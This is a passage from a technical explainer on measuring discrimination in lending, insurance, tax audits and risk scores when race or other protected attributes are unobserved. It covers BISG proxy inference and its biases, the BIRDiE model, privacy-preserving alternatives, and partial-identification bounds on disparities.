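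Xin and colleagues took a version of BISG that also uses first names and tested it on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. The method gave each voter the label of the most likely group, and it was right for 81% of them. But their figures imply that it correctly labelled 91% of white voters and only 65% of Black voters. It labelled almost a third of Black voters as white.

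### Cut-offs and weights

The auditor then has to turn these probabilities into an approval rate for each group. The *cut-off estimate* assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a chosen level, such as 80%, and drops anyone whose probability doesn't exceed that level for any group. Some analysts instead assign everyone to their most likely group. The *weighted estimate* splits each person between the groups, so the person in the example counts as 0.86 of a Black applicant and 0.14 of a white one.

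Assigning people to groups distorts the gap even if every probability is correct. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, derive the error within a single area for the likeliest-group method, assuming that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race there:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − e₁ − e₀)

e₁ is the share of people labelled as protected who belong to the comparison group, and e₀ is the share labelled as comparison who belong to the protected group. If e₁ is 20% and e₀ is 10%, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.

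Assigning each person to their most likely group also misstates the groups' sizes. Chasalow and colleagues found that this method overstated the white share of Florida voters by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the voters' probabilities of being white understated it by 1.4 points.

When an auditor combines several areas, however, assigning people to groups can exaggerate the gap. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a richer and a poorer neighbourhood of 100 applicants each. The comparison group makes up 70% of the richer neighbourhood, and the protected group 70% of the poorer one. The auditor infers group from neighbourhood alone with a 50% cut-off, which labels everyone in the richer neighbourhood as comparison and everyone in the poorer one as protected.

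The first two lending policies below are theirs, and the third reverses the group preference in the second. Each gap is the comparison group's approval rate minus the protected group's, in percentage points.

| Approval rates (comparison group / protected group) | True gap | Cut-off estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer area 100% / 100%, poorer area 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Richer area 70% / 80%, poorer area 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
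| Richer area 80% / 70%, poorer area 30% / 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

The cut-off estimate is too high in every row because it counts the whole difference between the neighbourhoods as a difference between the groups. The weighted estimate is correct in the first row, where the lender treats neighbours alike. The weighted estimate is too high when the protected group does better than its neighbours and too low when the group does worse.

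### The bias of the weighted estimate

A *proxy cell* contains everyone with the same values of the proxies, such as all the people with one surname in one tract. Let p be the share of the cell who belong to the protected group, and let r₁ and r₀ be the approval rates of the protected and comparison groups within it. The cell's overall approval rate is

p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀

The weighted estimate applies this overall rate to the protected group instead of r₁. For each person in the cell, the resulting error in the protected group's count of approvals is

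p × [p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀] − p × r₁ = −p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

The quantity p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) is the *covariance* of group and outcome within the cell. It is negative if the protected group does worse than other people in the cell. Let C be its average over everyone in the data, and let q be the protected group's share of all applicants. Chen and colleagues prove that the error in the protected group's approval rate is −C/q in a large sample. The comparison group's error is C/(1 − q), so the error in the risk difference is

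estimated RD − true RD = −C/q − C/(1 − q) = −C / [q(1 − q)]

Suppose a single cell is split evenly between the groups, with approval rates of 50% for the protected group and 70% for the comparison group. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.05, and dividing by 0.25 and reversing the sign gives an error of +20 points. The true risk difference is −20 points, so the weighted estimate is zero. Everyone in the cell counts half towards each group, so both groups appear to have an approval rate of 60%.

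More informative proxies reduce the error. If half of the applicants live in areas where 90% of people belong to the protected group, the other half live in areas where 10% do, and the approval rates stay at 50% and 70%, the weighted estimate of the gap is 12.8 points, which is still more than a third below the true gap of 20 points.

The weighted estimate is unbiased if C is zero, for example because the average outcome within each cell is the same for every group. Chen and colleagues note that this holds automatically when an algorithm makes the decisions and the proxies include all of its inputs, since people in the same cell then get the same decision. It is much less plausible when the decisions are made by a loan officer who meets applicants, or by an algorithm with undisclosed inputs.

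### A test on mortgage applications

Chen and colleagues tested both estimates on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 with self-reported race. The public data contain no surnames, so they inferred race from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract. In one tract in Autauga County, Alabama, for instance, every applicant counted as 86% white, 10% Black, 2% Hispanic and 1% Asian or Pacific Islander.

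The cut-off estimate overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants because it underestimated approval rates for the two minority groups but was accurate for white applicants. The cut-off selects Black and Hispanic applicants from tracts where their own group predominates, and applicants from these groups were approved less often in those tracts than elsewhere.

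Raising the cut-off from 50% to 80% and then 90% made the overstatement worse. It also discarded more of the data, as the share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5% at a cut-off of 50% to 63% at 90%. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low cut-off is best. At 50%, differences within tracts, which shrink the estimated gap, happened to offset more of the differences between tracts, which enlarge it. An auditor without the true labels cannot tell at which cut-off the two would cancel.

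The weighted estimate understated the same gaps because most people lived in tracts where white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Asian and Pacific Islander applicants were less segregated from other groups. For them, the weighted estimate understated the gap only very slightly, and the cut-off estimate could be too high or too low.

An auditor can therefore use the public data as a partial check on any single estimate. If both methods give similar answers, the choice between them matters little, though both could still be wrong because of errors in the underlying probabilities. If the answers differ widely, the auditor needs a reason to believe one set of assumptions, or must accept a range instead of a single estimate.

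### Car loans

The most controversial use of BISG has been in American car lending, where lenders generally may not ask about race. In December 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally, a large car-loan company, to pay $98 million, including $80 million for its customers, over discrimination in the markups that dealers could add to borrowers' interest rates. The agencies had inferred the borrowers' race. They brought similar cases against Honda's finance arm, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota's finance arm in 2015 and 2016.

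The CFPB's *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014) supports BISG with a test on mortgage applicants who had reported their race, and describes the method as more accurate than surname or address alone. According to Rata Associates' *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026), adding up the probabilities in that test overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by 4%.

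A trade group for lenders commissioned its own test on mortgage data, which found significant bias and high error rates, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *AFSA Study Disputes Bureau's Indirect Auto Finance Methodology*. Republican staff on the House Financial Services Committee called the Bureau's approach "junk science". The two tests are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests, because BISG can count the members of each group fairly well and still misstate the gap in what they pay. The error in that gap depends on how BISG's mistakes relate to prices.

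Errors in inferred race can make disparities look larger or smaller than they are. Xin and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage data in which inferred race overstated disparities, and one of loan approvals in which it understated them compared with race judged from photographs. The Ally case raised a further difficulty because the money had to go to particular people. Mistakes about individuals can balance out in an estimate of total harm, but they can still send refunds to the wrong borrowers and leave those who were harmed without compensation.

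The use of inferred race is spreading to insurance. Xin and colleagues report that Colorado's draft testing rules and New York's guidance to insurers both include the possibility of inferring race where insurers have no direct data on it.

### Tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers for their race or use it to choose whom to audit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) inferred race to find out whether the agency nevertheless audited Black taxpayers more often. According to Stanford HAI (2023), they had anonymised data on more than 148 million returns and about 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year, an overall audit rate of 0.54%.

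Researchers estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* gives the difference in the 2023 version of the study as 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points. The researchers report a range because the inferred probabilities do not determine a single value.

The weighted estimate may not be exact here, even though the IRS did not know anyone's race. The agency chose returns using income, dependants and tax credits, which surname and address do not capture. If Black taxpayers claimed a heavily audited credit more often than white neighbours with the same surname, race and audits would still be related within a proxy cell. A decision-maker's ignorance of race makes C zero only if the proxies also cover everything else the decision depended on.

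With so many tax returns in the audit data, random error in the inferred race matters far less than bias. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) finds in simulations that uncertainty in BISG's probabilities generally adds little to the variance of an estimated disparity. Accounting for this uncertainty made the standard errors of the tax-audit estimates only slightly larger.

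Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims but received 43% of the audits of claimants. These shares imply that the IRS audited Black claimants at about 2.8 times the rate of other claimants.

Elzayn and colleagues attribute this difference largely to a policy of looking for overclaimed refundable credits before other kinds of underpayment. If the IRS instead selected the same number of claimants by their total underreported tax, it would audit fewer Black taxpayers and detect more unpaid tax, although each audit would cost more. The inferred data were useful for finding a cause and comparing policies but left the size of the gap uncertain.

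### Treating surnames as independent of the outcome

Instead of the assumption behind the weighted estimate, McCartan and colleagues assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. Race itself may affect the outcome in any way. Surname then serves as an *instrumental variable*, meaning that it carries information about race but has no other connection to the outcome.

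An example with two surnames shows why this helps. Suppose that in one neighbourhood 80% of people with the first surname are Black and 20% are white, and that these shares are reversed for the second surname. A lender approves 54% of applicants with the first surname and 66% of those with the second. If b and w are the approval rates for Black and white applicants, then

0.8b + 0.2w = 54%

0.2b + 0.8w = 66%

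The only solution is b = 50% and w = 70%, a gap of 20 points. If the two surnames are equally common, the weighted estimate of the gap from the same data is only 7.2 points. Real data contain many surnames and sampling error, so McCartan and colleagues fit a statistical model, BIRDiE, instead of solving the equations exactly.

They tested it on a million North Carolina voters by estimating how much more often Black voters registered as Democrats than white voters did:

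| Method | Gap in Democratic registration (points) |
|---|---|
| Reported race | 54.6 |
| Weighted estimate | 24.1 |
| Likeliest group | 32.5 |
| BIRDiE | 48.5 |

Labelling each person with their most likely group understated this gap, whereas using cut-offs had overstated the gaps in mortgage approval. Black and white voters often register with different parties even if they live on the same street, so differences within areas had a much larger effect here. More precise addresses made little difference to the accuracy of any method. McCartan and colleagues therefore advise analysts to make sure the probabilities are well *calibrated* before trying to label more individuals correctly. When they are, about 70% of the people given a 70% probability of being Black are Black.

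BIRDiE's assumption fails if decision-makers respond to surnames, as a recruiter might when reading CVs. It also fails if surnames indicate a national origin that affects the outcome. To check for this, the researchers sorted surnames into nine groups by origin and found small remaining correlations with party, mostly around 0.01. Adding these groups to the model changed the estimated registration rates by 1 percentage point on average and 3.6 points at most.

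They then applied BIRDiE to 17 million tax returns from 2019, for which the true disparities were unknown. They estimated that 10.6% of white filers claimed the mortgage interest deduction, compared with 6.5% of Black, 4.6% of Hispanic and about 12% of Asian filers. Differences in home ownership could account for the lower rate among Black filers, but Hispanic filers claimed the deduction 2.5 percentage points less often than their rate of mortgage holding would suggest.

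*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) adapts this approach to lending with simpler estimators that match BIRDiE in large samples. One version infers race from surname alone. Leaving out location makes the race probabilities less precise, but the independence assumption then has to hold only for surname.

The weighted estimate and BIRDiE rely on assumptions that an auditor cannot test without knowing people's true race. McCartan and colleagues prove that, within an area, the weighted estimate and the simplest version of their method give different answers unless the proxies identify race perfectly or the weighted estimate shows no difference. To choose between them, the auditor therefore has to know how the decisions were made. The weighted estimate suits an algorithm whose inputs are all available, while BIRDiE suits decisions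 that may depend on race or its consequences but not on names.

### Inferred race in a regression

Besides measuring raw gaps, auditors often run regressions that include both inferred race and legitimate factors. Xin and colleagues examined this practice by matching the North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. All the premiums were for drivers with the same car, good credit and a clean record.

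Black voters' premiums were on average $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when grouped by reported race. Labelling errors alone would have shrunk this gap to $1.71. The group the method labelled as Black included many white voters, so its average premium would have been only $2.08 above the true white average. The group labelled as white included many Black voters, so its average would have been $0.37 above the true white average.

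The regression on inferred race gave a gap of $3.42. The method tends to assign people the predominant race in their area, so its errors follow the same geographic pattern as insurance prices. Controlling for age, sex and the postcode's income, poverty and unemployment reduced the gap to $1.74 by reported race and $2.27 by inferred race, so using inferred race still overstated the gap by about 30%. For Hispanic voters, the raw gap by inferred race was slightly too small. An auditor who saw only the inferred results could not have known whether they overstated or understated a gap.

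### Using inferred groups to correct a model

Engineers can also use inferred attributes to reduce a disparity. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) tests six correction methods on three datasets, with race or sex inferred at varying levels of accuracy. The method least sensitive to inference errors was the *disparate impact remover*, which adjusts the input features until their distributions are similar across groups. When the inferences were reasonably accurate, the corrected models were fairer than the best uncorrected model and predicted about as well.

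Overall accuracy alone doesn't show whether an inference is good enough for estimating disparities. The same article describes work by Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues, who inferred a protected attribute with several models that were all 82% to 85% accurate. The models still differed in how well they measured fairness because they made different patterns of mistakes. If most mistakes involve members of the protected group who live in mainly white areas, a correction may overlook those people while helping others in the group.

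Some newer methods need no census table. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, use the other attributes to look for hidden clusters of people, treat the clusters as the missing groups, and limit how far predictions depend on them. But the strongest clusters in a loan dataset might reflect age or occupation instead of race. Without at least some true labels, an engineer could equalise predictions between the wrong groups.

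Chasalow and colleagues' method, ℓBISG, starts from lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write, and finds clusters of similar names. The lists alone are unreliable. For example, one list of Asian surnames included Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. ℓBISG therefore also uses how common each cluster is in areas with different populations.

Suppose that 17% of people have a name from a particular cluster in an area where 80% belong to a group, and 8% do in an area where 20% belong. If the share of members with these names is the same in both areas, and so is the share of non-members, the same kind of equations as before give shares of 20% for members and 5% for non-members. The method was tested on American voter files, the 1900 census and Lebanon's voter registry, where it inferred people's religious sect. Its accuracy was comparable to BISG's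 where BISG could be used, and good where BISG was impossible.

### Objections to inference, and the alternatives

The Lebanese example illustrates one objection to these methods. An employer or a government can use the same tool as an auditor to infer people's religion, including that of people who chose not to disclose it. Removing a question from a form protects applicants less if anyone can estimate the answer from their names.

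Another objection is that inference imposes categories on people. Software that guesses sex from first names can misclassify transgender people, and it usually offers only two options, neither of which is correct for non-binary people. BISG performs poorly for people who take a spouse's surname after an interracial marriage. In North Carolina, only 20% of the people whom Xin and colleagues' method classified as "other" belonged in that category.

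Defenders can reply that an audit does not need to label anybody. The weighted estimate and BIRDiE use probabilities to calculate group averages, and the auditor can delete the probabilities afterwards. This only partly answers the objection to categories, since a group that the proxies cannot distinguish will not appear in the results. The reply is also a weaker defence of correction methods that treat people differently by inferred group.

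The most direct alternative is to ask a random subsample of applicants for their protected attribute, which American lenders may do under Regulation B's exception for self-tests. With answers from 1,000 people in each group and approval rates near 60%, a lender could estimate the gap in approval rates to within about 4 percentage points. If only 100 of the respondents belonged to the protected group, the margin would be about 10 points. A larger sample would narrow the margin but not remove the bias from selective nonresponse.

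An auditor can combine inference with a survey. The respondents' answers let the auditor check whether the inferred probabilities are calibrated and estimate C, the covariance that biases the weighted estimate. The auditor can then correct the estimate for the full set of applicants. This is better than choosing a cut-off without any true labels, but the respondents must be representative of the other applicants.

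Applicants might be more willing to answer if the company never saw their answers. Xin and colleagues cite a UK government report that recommends *data intermediaries*, trusted third parties that hold demographic data. The company would send its decisions to the intermediary, which would match them to people's answers and return only each group's approval rate. Everyone would have to trust the intermediary to keep the records secure, and the company would have to send it identifiable data, which privacy law may restrict.

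*Secure multiparty computation* keeps any one organisation from seeing the answers. In a simple version, each applicant turns their answer, 1 for the protected group and 0 for the comparison group, into two random-looking numbers. Someone in the protected group might send 637 to the company and 364 to an auditor. These add up to 1,001, or 1 without the thousands. Neither the company nor the auditor can work out the answer from its own number alone.

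The company tells the auditor which applicants it approved, and both add up their own numbers for those people. Adding the two totals and again dropping the thousands gives the number of approved applicants from the protected group, as long as there are fewer than 1,000. Doing the same for all applicants gives the size of the group, and dividing the number approved by that size gives the group's approval rate. The cryptographic protocols in Kilbertus's work extend the idea to checking and training models.

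The 2025 article on correction methods describes multiparty computation as hard to achieve in practice because all users must be online at the same time. The simple count above avoids this problem because applicants send their numbers once and can then leave. But the company and the auditor could recover everyone's answer if they pooled their numbers, and a total for a very small group could reveal an individual's answer. Encryption also can't make people answer truthfully or supply answers from past applicants who were never asked. For old records like the 2014 tax returns, inference may be the only practical option, but an organisation designing a new application process can still ask.

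## Bounding a disparity that the data cannot settle

Each method in the previous section gives a single figure by assuming something that an auditor without group labels cannot check. The auditor can instead drop the assumption and calculate the lowest and highest disparities compatible with the data.

### Two datasets that share only the proxies

In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) consider an auditor with two datasets. One, from a lender, contains decisions and proxies for group membership, such as surname and address. The other, perhaps from a census, contains the same proxies and each person's group. The datasets share no identifier that would let the auditor match individuals, so the auditor never observes a person's decision and group together.

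Suppose that 60% of the applicants in one proxy cell were approved, and that half of them belong to the protected group:

| | Protected group | Comparison group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | ? | ? | 60% |
| Rejected | ? | ? | 40% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The totals, or *margins*, leave one entry undetermined. If 50 people from each group apply and the lender approves 60 in total, it may have approved 30 from each group, or 10 from the protected group and all 50 from the comparison group. Both possibilities produce the same two datasets, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. Kallus and colleagues prove that the disparity is unidentifiable whenever some cells contain both groups and both decisions, which is almost always true in practice.

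### The range within one cell

Let r be the share of the cell that the lender approved, p the share in the protected group, and x the share that is both. Clearly x cannot be larger than r or p. It also has a minimum, because the lender rejected only 1 − r of the cell. Even if all of those people belonged to the protected group, p − (1 − r) of the cell would be approved members of the group. So

max(0, r + p − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(r, p)

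Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Dividing them by p gives the range for the group's approval rate.

In the example, x lies between 10% and 50% of the cell, so the protected group's approval rate lies anywhere from 20% to 100%. If 95% of the cell belonged to the group, x would lie between 55% and 60%, and the rate between about 58% and 63%. The range shrinks because the cell's approval rate is then close to the group's. The range also shrinks if the lender makes the same decision for almost everyone in the cell. With half the cell in the group and 98% of the cell approved, the group's rate is at least 96%.

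The comparison group makes up only 5% of the second cell, and its approval rate there could be anything from 0% to 100%. This uncertainty matters little if most of the comparison group is in other cells.

### Combining the cells

To get a range for the whole population, the auditor averages the lower limits of x over all applicants, which gives L, and the upper limits, which gives H. Let q be the protected group's share of all applicants and r̄ the overall approval rate. Every approval that does not go to the protected group goes to the comparison group, so the extremes of the risk difference are

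lowest RD = L/q − (r̄ − L)/(1 − q)

highest RD = H/q − (r̄ − H)/(1 − q)

Kallus and colleagues prove that every value between these two is compatible with the data and that no value outside them is.

Take two areas with equal numbers of applicants:

| | Protected group's share | Approved | Lowest x | Highest x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 90% | 47% | 37% | 47% |
| Area 2 | 10% | 73% | 0% | 10% |
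| Both | 50% | 60% | 18.5% | 28.5% |

At one extreme, the lender approved 37% of the protected group and 83% of the comparison group, a risk difference of −46 points. At the other, it approved 57% and 63%, a difference of −6 points. So even without knowing anyone's group, the auditor knows that the protected group did worse, but the size of the gap remains very uncertain.

This conclusion requires the 90% and 10% to be correct for applicants. If they come from a census and a different mix of people applies for loans, the true disparity can fall outside the range.

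With three or more groups, the gaps are linked, because an approval counted toward one group cannot be counted toward another. Kallus and colleagues use linear programming to find which gaps can occur together.

### True and false positive rates

Some fairness criteria compare only people with the same true outcome. One of the paper's examples is an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The *true positive rate* is the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the algorithm recommends one. The *false positive rate* is the share of patients not needing a high dose for whom it still recommends one.

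These rates are harder to bound because the auditor does not know how many members of each group need a high dose. Suppose 100 patients have the same proxies and 90 of them belong to the protected group. Of the 70 who need a high dose, the algorithm identifies 50 and misses 20. The protected group's true positive rate is lowest if all ten patients from the comparison group are among the 50. The protected group then has 40 correct recommendations and 20 misses, a rate of 67%. The rate is highest if those ten are among the 20 misses, which leaves the protected group with 50 correct recommendations and 10 misses, a rate of 83%.

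With many cells, the auditor adds up the fewest possible correct recommendations and the most possible misses to find the lowest rate, and does the reverse for the highest. The same calculation among patients who need a low dose gives the range for the false positive rate. The calculation requires the true outcome for everyone, which a lender does not have for the people it rejected.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

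The strongest assumption that Kallus and colleagues consider is that group and outcome are unrelated within each cell. They regard it as unrealistic in most applications. Under this assumption, the range narrows to a single value, which for approval rates is the weighted estimate from the previous section (−20.8 points in the two-area example).

A milder assumption is *smoothness*, which limits how quickly the make-up of a set of people can change as the proxy changes. If 10% of approved applicants with incomes of $50,000 are Black, the share among those with incomes of $51,000 should be similar. This rules out extreme cases where all the approvals go to one group at one income and to another group at a slightly higher income. The two datasets cannot confirm the assumption, though they can show that a very strict version is false.

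### Mortgages and warfarin

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 14,903 American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The applicants were white, Black, or Asian and Pacific Islander, with incomes of up to $100,000. The researchers hid the applicants' race and used county, income or both as proxies. The ranges all contained the true disparity, but they were wide and all included zero. Sampling error added little to their width. County was the more informative proxy, and adding income to it barely helped.

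The smoothness assumption narrowed the range based on income alone. The approval rate for white applicants was then higher than or about the same as the rate for Black applicants, but the gap between white and Asian applicants could still go either way. The assumption could not narrow the range further, because it was already the strictest version consistent with the data. A lender that also had applicants' surnames might get narrower ranges.

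The warfarin test used 4,891 patients whose doctors had found the right dose over several weeks. The proxies for race were the patients' other medications and two genes related to both race and the dose a patient needs. The genes alone showed that the algorithm identified the need for a high dose less often in Asian patients than in others. Genes and medications together showed that it identified this need more often in Black patients than in everyone else. The comparison between white and Black patients remained unclear with every set of proxies.

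Few auditors have proxies this good. A lender that asked for genetic data would also raise greater privacy concerns than one that asked for race.

### Adding a small labelled sample

In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues obtain much narrower ranges for an auditor who knows the true group of a small subset of people and has group probabilities for everyone else. They calculate two estimates that lie on either side of the true disparity under a condition the auditor can check using the subset.

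The first is the weighted estimate. The second, the *linear estimate*, is the slope of a line fitted to people's outcomes against their probabilities of belonging to the protected group. From area 2 to area 1, that probability rises by 80 points and the approval rate falls by 26, so the linear estimate of the risk difference is −26/0.8 = −32.5 points.

Suppose that the true approval rates in the example are these:

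| | Protected group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 45% | 65% |
| Area 2 | 55% | 75% |
| Both | 46% | 74% |

The true risk difference is −28 points. The weighted estimate, −20.8, is too close to zero because it leaves out the gap between neighbours. The linear estimate is too far from zero because it attributes the entire difference between the areas to group membership, although people in area 1, whatever their group, are approved 10 points less often than similar people in area 2.

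The errors depend on two covariances. C, from the previous section, is the average covariance of group and outcome among people with the same probability. Let K be the average covariance of probability and outcome among people in the same group, and var(p) the variance of the probabilities. Then

weighted estimate = true RD − C/[q(1 − q)]

linear estimate = true RD + K/var(p)

If C and K have the same sign, the estimates err in opposite directions and the true disparity lies between them. In the example, C and K are both negative. If people in area 1 were approved more often than people of the same group in area 2, K would be positive and both estimates would be too high. The auditor uses the labelled subset to check the signs of C and K.

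The two estimates always have the same sign, since the weighted estimate is the linear one multiplied by the positive factor var(p)/[q(1 − q)]. Apart from sampling error, the resulting range therefore never includes zero. An auditor should not treat the exclusion of zero as a separate finding, because the evidence for the direction of the disparity is only as good as the evidence that C and K have the same sign.

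For their main test, Elzayn and colleagues trained a model to predict who voted in 2016 in six southern states where voters report their race. They measured the model's disparities between Black and other voters on samples of 150,000 people, of whom 1,500 had labels. Allowing for sampling error, their ranges always contained the true disparity. They were on average 3.8 times narrower than the ranges from Kallus and colleagues' method, which ran from about −50 to +50 points. On the COMPAS data, with 613 of 1,226 people labelled, Elzayn and colleagues' ranges were 1.7 times narrower.

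Much of this advantage comes from having labels, which Kallus and colleagues' method does not use. A fair comparison would also include an estimate from the labelled people alone. If 300 of the 1,500 voters were Black, comparing them directly with the other 1,200 would give the difference in rates to within about 6 percentage points. An auditor with labels for half of the COMPAS sample needs probabilities even less.

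An engineer can also use the linear estimate as a limit while training a model. Elzayn and colleagues did this with Florida voters and kept the true disparity below the target in all 12 experiments. Applying the limit only to the labelled voters never kept the disparity below the target.

The previous section's range for the racial disparity in tax audits comes from an earlier version of this method. For that version, Elzayn and colleagues took the true race of some taxpayers from voter registration records. If race, neighbourhood and audits are related differently among people who are not registered to vote, the check could succeed for the labelled taxpayers but fail for the rest.

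### Overlapping datasets

In *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues consider a bank whose model uses savings and occupation. The bank's records contain both, and a census contains occupation and ethnicity. Unlike the lender in the earlier examples, the bank can show the auditor how its model works. But the auditor still doesn't know how savings relate to ethnicity within each occupation.

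If all three attributes are yes-or-no variables, they have eight possible combinations, each with an unknown probability. The two datasets supply six independent equations, which leaves two probabilities free. The researchers try 100 values for each, giving up to 10,000 pairs, and calculate the disparity for every pair that fits the data.

In 25,000 simulated audits, the resulting range always contained the true difference in approval rates, but it was 57 percentage points wide on average. Averaging all the values in a range gave an estimate that was almost exactly right on average across the simulations, because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The errors in individual audits had a spread of about 15 points, so the estimate is a poor guide to the true difference in any one audit.

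The alternative is to assume a particular relationship between the unconnected attributes. Ramineni and colleagues tried two such assumptions with larger sets of attributes. On the COMPAS data, both gave the ratio of the groups' rates almost exactly. On census income data, one was off by 0.05 and the other by 0.16. An auditor without the complete data would not know whether the ratio they got was accurate.

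The range was more useful for the census data. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' rates of favourable decisions as a possible sign of discrimination. Every ratio of women's to men's rates that was compatible with the two datasets fell below 0.8, so an auditor could have raised the concern without knowing anyone's sex. The method's main limitation is the amount of computation it needs, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

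### Counterfactual fairness with hidden confounders

Hidden confounders can also mean that a causal measure of fairness is known only to within a range. In the earlier hiring example, a system selects 32% of liberal candidates and 48% of conservative ones. To split the 16-point gap into the effect of politics and the spurious effect, an analyst needs to know how often the liberals would have been selected had they been conservative. If wealth is missing from the data and the analyst assumes nothing about it, this rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The effect of politics then lies between −68 and +32 points and the spurious effect between −48 and +52, with the two adding up to −16.

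Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, narrow such ranges by using what the analyst knows about the causal graph. Their method has three steps:

1. Fast causal inference, the search algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, finds the graphs that fit the data. The analyst removes any that are impossible, such as those in which a criminal charge changes someone's age.
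2. A sampling algorithm draws thousands of complete causal models that have one of the remaining graphs and fit the data. Each includes the hidden confounders.
3. The analyst calculates the effect of interest in every sampled model and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The second step is possible even though a hidden confounder could take any number of values, because only its influence on the recorded variables matters. If these variables have few values, the confounder can influence them in only a limited number of ways. Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number of hidden states is always enough, and that number is 17 for four yes-or-no variables.

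They applied the method to the COMPAS data, counting any score above 5 out of 10 as high. The ranges below, in percentage points, show how much each kind of effect contributes to the difference in the rate of high scores:

| Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Raw difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants minus others | 0 | 0 | +23 to +28 | +25 |
| Over 30 minus under 30 | −45 to −3 | −11 to −4 | −26 to +32 | −20 |
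| Men minus women | 0 | −2 to +17 | −13 to +15 | +6 |

The range for race is narrow because the graph that Rho and colleagues settled on has no directed path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by construction, the spurious effect has to equal the whole raw difference, and the 4-point width is essentially sampling error. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that another search algorithm might produce a different graph. If that graph had an arrow from race to the score, the range could be much wider. They also argue that a spurious effect is still unfair when it appears in an algorithm's score, because the scoring algorithm may be inferring something like a defendant's postcode and penalising it.

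For age, the table suggests that COMPAS gives older people lower scores directly, which agrees with Rudin and colleagues' analysis. The study's other results are less clear. The calculated effect of making people older instead of younger was between −23.5 and +0.1 points, but an average over everyone was between −0.4 and +9.8, which points in the opposite direction. For sex, the indirect and spurious ranges both include zero, so the data do not show why men receive more high scores.

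Unlike those of Kallus and colleagues, these ranges also leave out the most extreme 5% of the sampled models. Which models count as extreme depends partly on the *prior*, the probabilities that the sampling algorithm assigns to different models before it uses the data. Suppose the data allow any effect from −40 to +10 points. A prior that favours small effects might produce a 95% range of −5 to +5, and a larger sample would not correct it. In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) warn of a related problem, that the priors of general-purpose models for estimating causal effects may exclude some values that the data allow. They propose a model designed to cover every value that the data allow.

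### When the range includes zero

Suppose a regulator receives one of these three ranges for the difference in approval rates at a bank:

| Range (points) | What the regulator can conclude |
|---|---|
| −46 to −6 | The protected group is approved less often, by at least 6 points |
| −36 to +4 | The group may be at a large disadvantage, at none, or at a slight advantage |
| −3 to +2 | Any gap is small |

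The method of Kallus and colleagues gives the second range for the two-area example in the previous section, where the true difference was −20 points and the weighted estimate was −12.8. It would be wrong to report that the audit found no disparity, because the data are just as compatible with a gap of 36 points as with none. The range does rule out some claims, such as that the bank approves the protected group 10 points more often.

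The regulator also has no reason to prefer the middle of the range. The limits come from arithmetic, and the data do not make −16 any more likely than −30 or zero. Anyone who reports a single figure has added an assumption, and when the range includes zero, the direction of the reported disparity depends on that assumption. In the dispute over car loans, for example, the lenders and the CFPB could have argued about whether borrowers' race was related to their interest rates among people with the same surname and address, instead of about how often the method guessed a person's race correctly.

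An analysis is more useful when it reports the range next to the estimate and states the assumption that narrows the range to that estimate. Tomar similarly proposes that any audit publish each rate with the baseline readers need to interpret it.

When the range is wide, collecting ten times as many loan records would barely change it, but a more informative proxy or a few hundred true labels, perhaps from a self-test, could narrow it considerably. If a regulator treated every range that includes zero as a clean result, lenders would have a reason to keep their data poor, but treating such a range as proof of a violation would punish them for lacking information that the law generally forbids them to request. A reasonable middle course is to require a labelled sample whenever the range includes a serious disparity.

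Even the first range in the table shows only that approval rates differ, and a resolving attribute such as credit history might explain the difference. If the auditor's data also lack that attribute, the range for the disparity that remains after controlling for it will usually be wider and may again include zero.

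## How much hidden confounding a conclusion can withstand

In the hiring example, the effect of politics could lie anywhere from −68 to +32 points because the analyst assumed nothing about the hidden confounder, wealth. But an analyst can usually rule out some confounders as implausibly strong. Sensitivity analysis uses that knowledge by calculating how a conclusion changes as the assumed confounder gets stronger.

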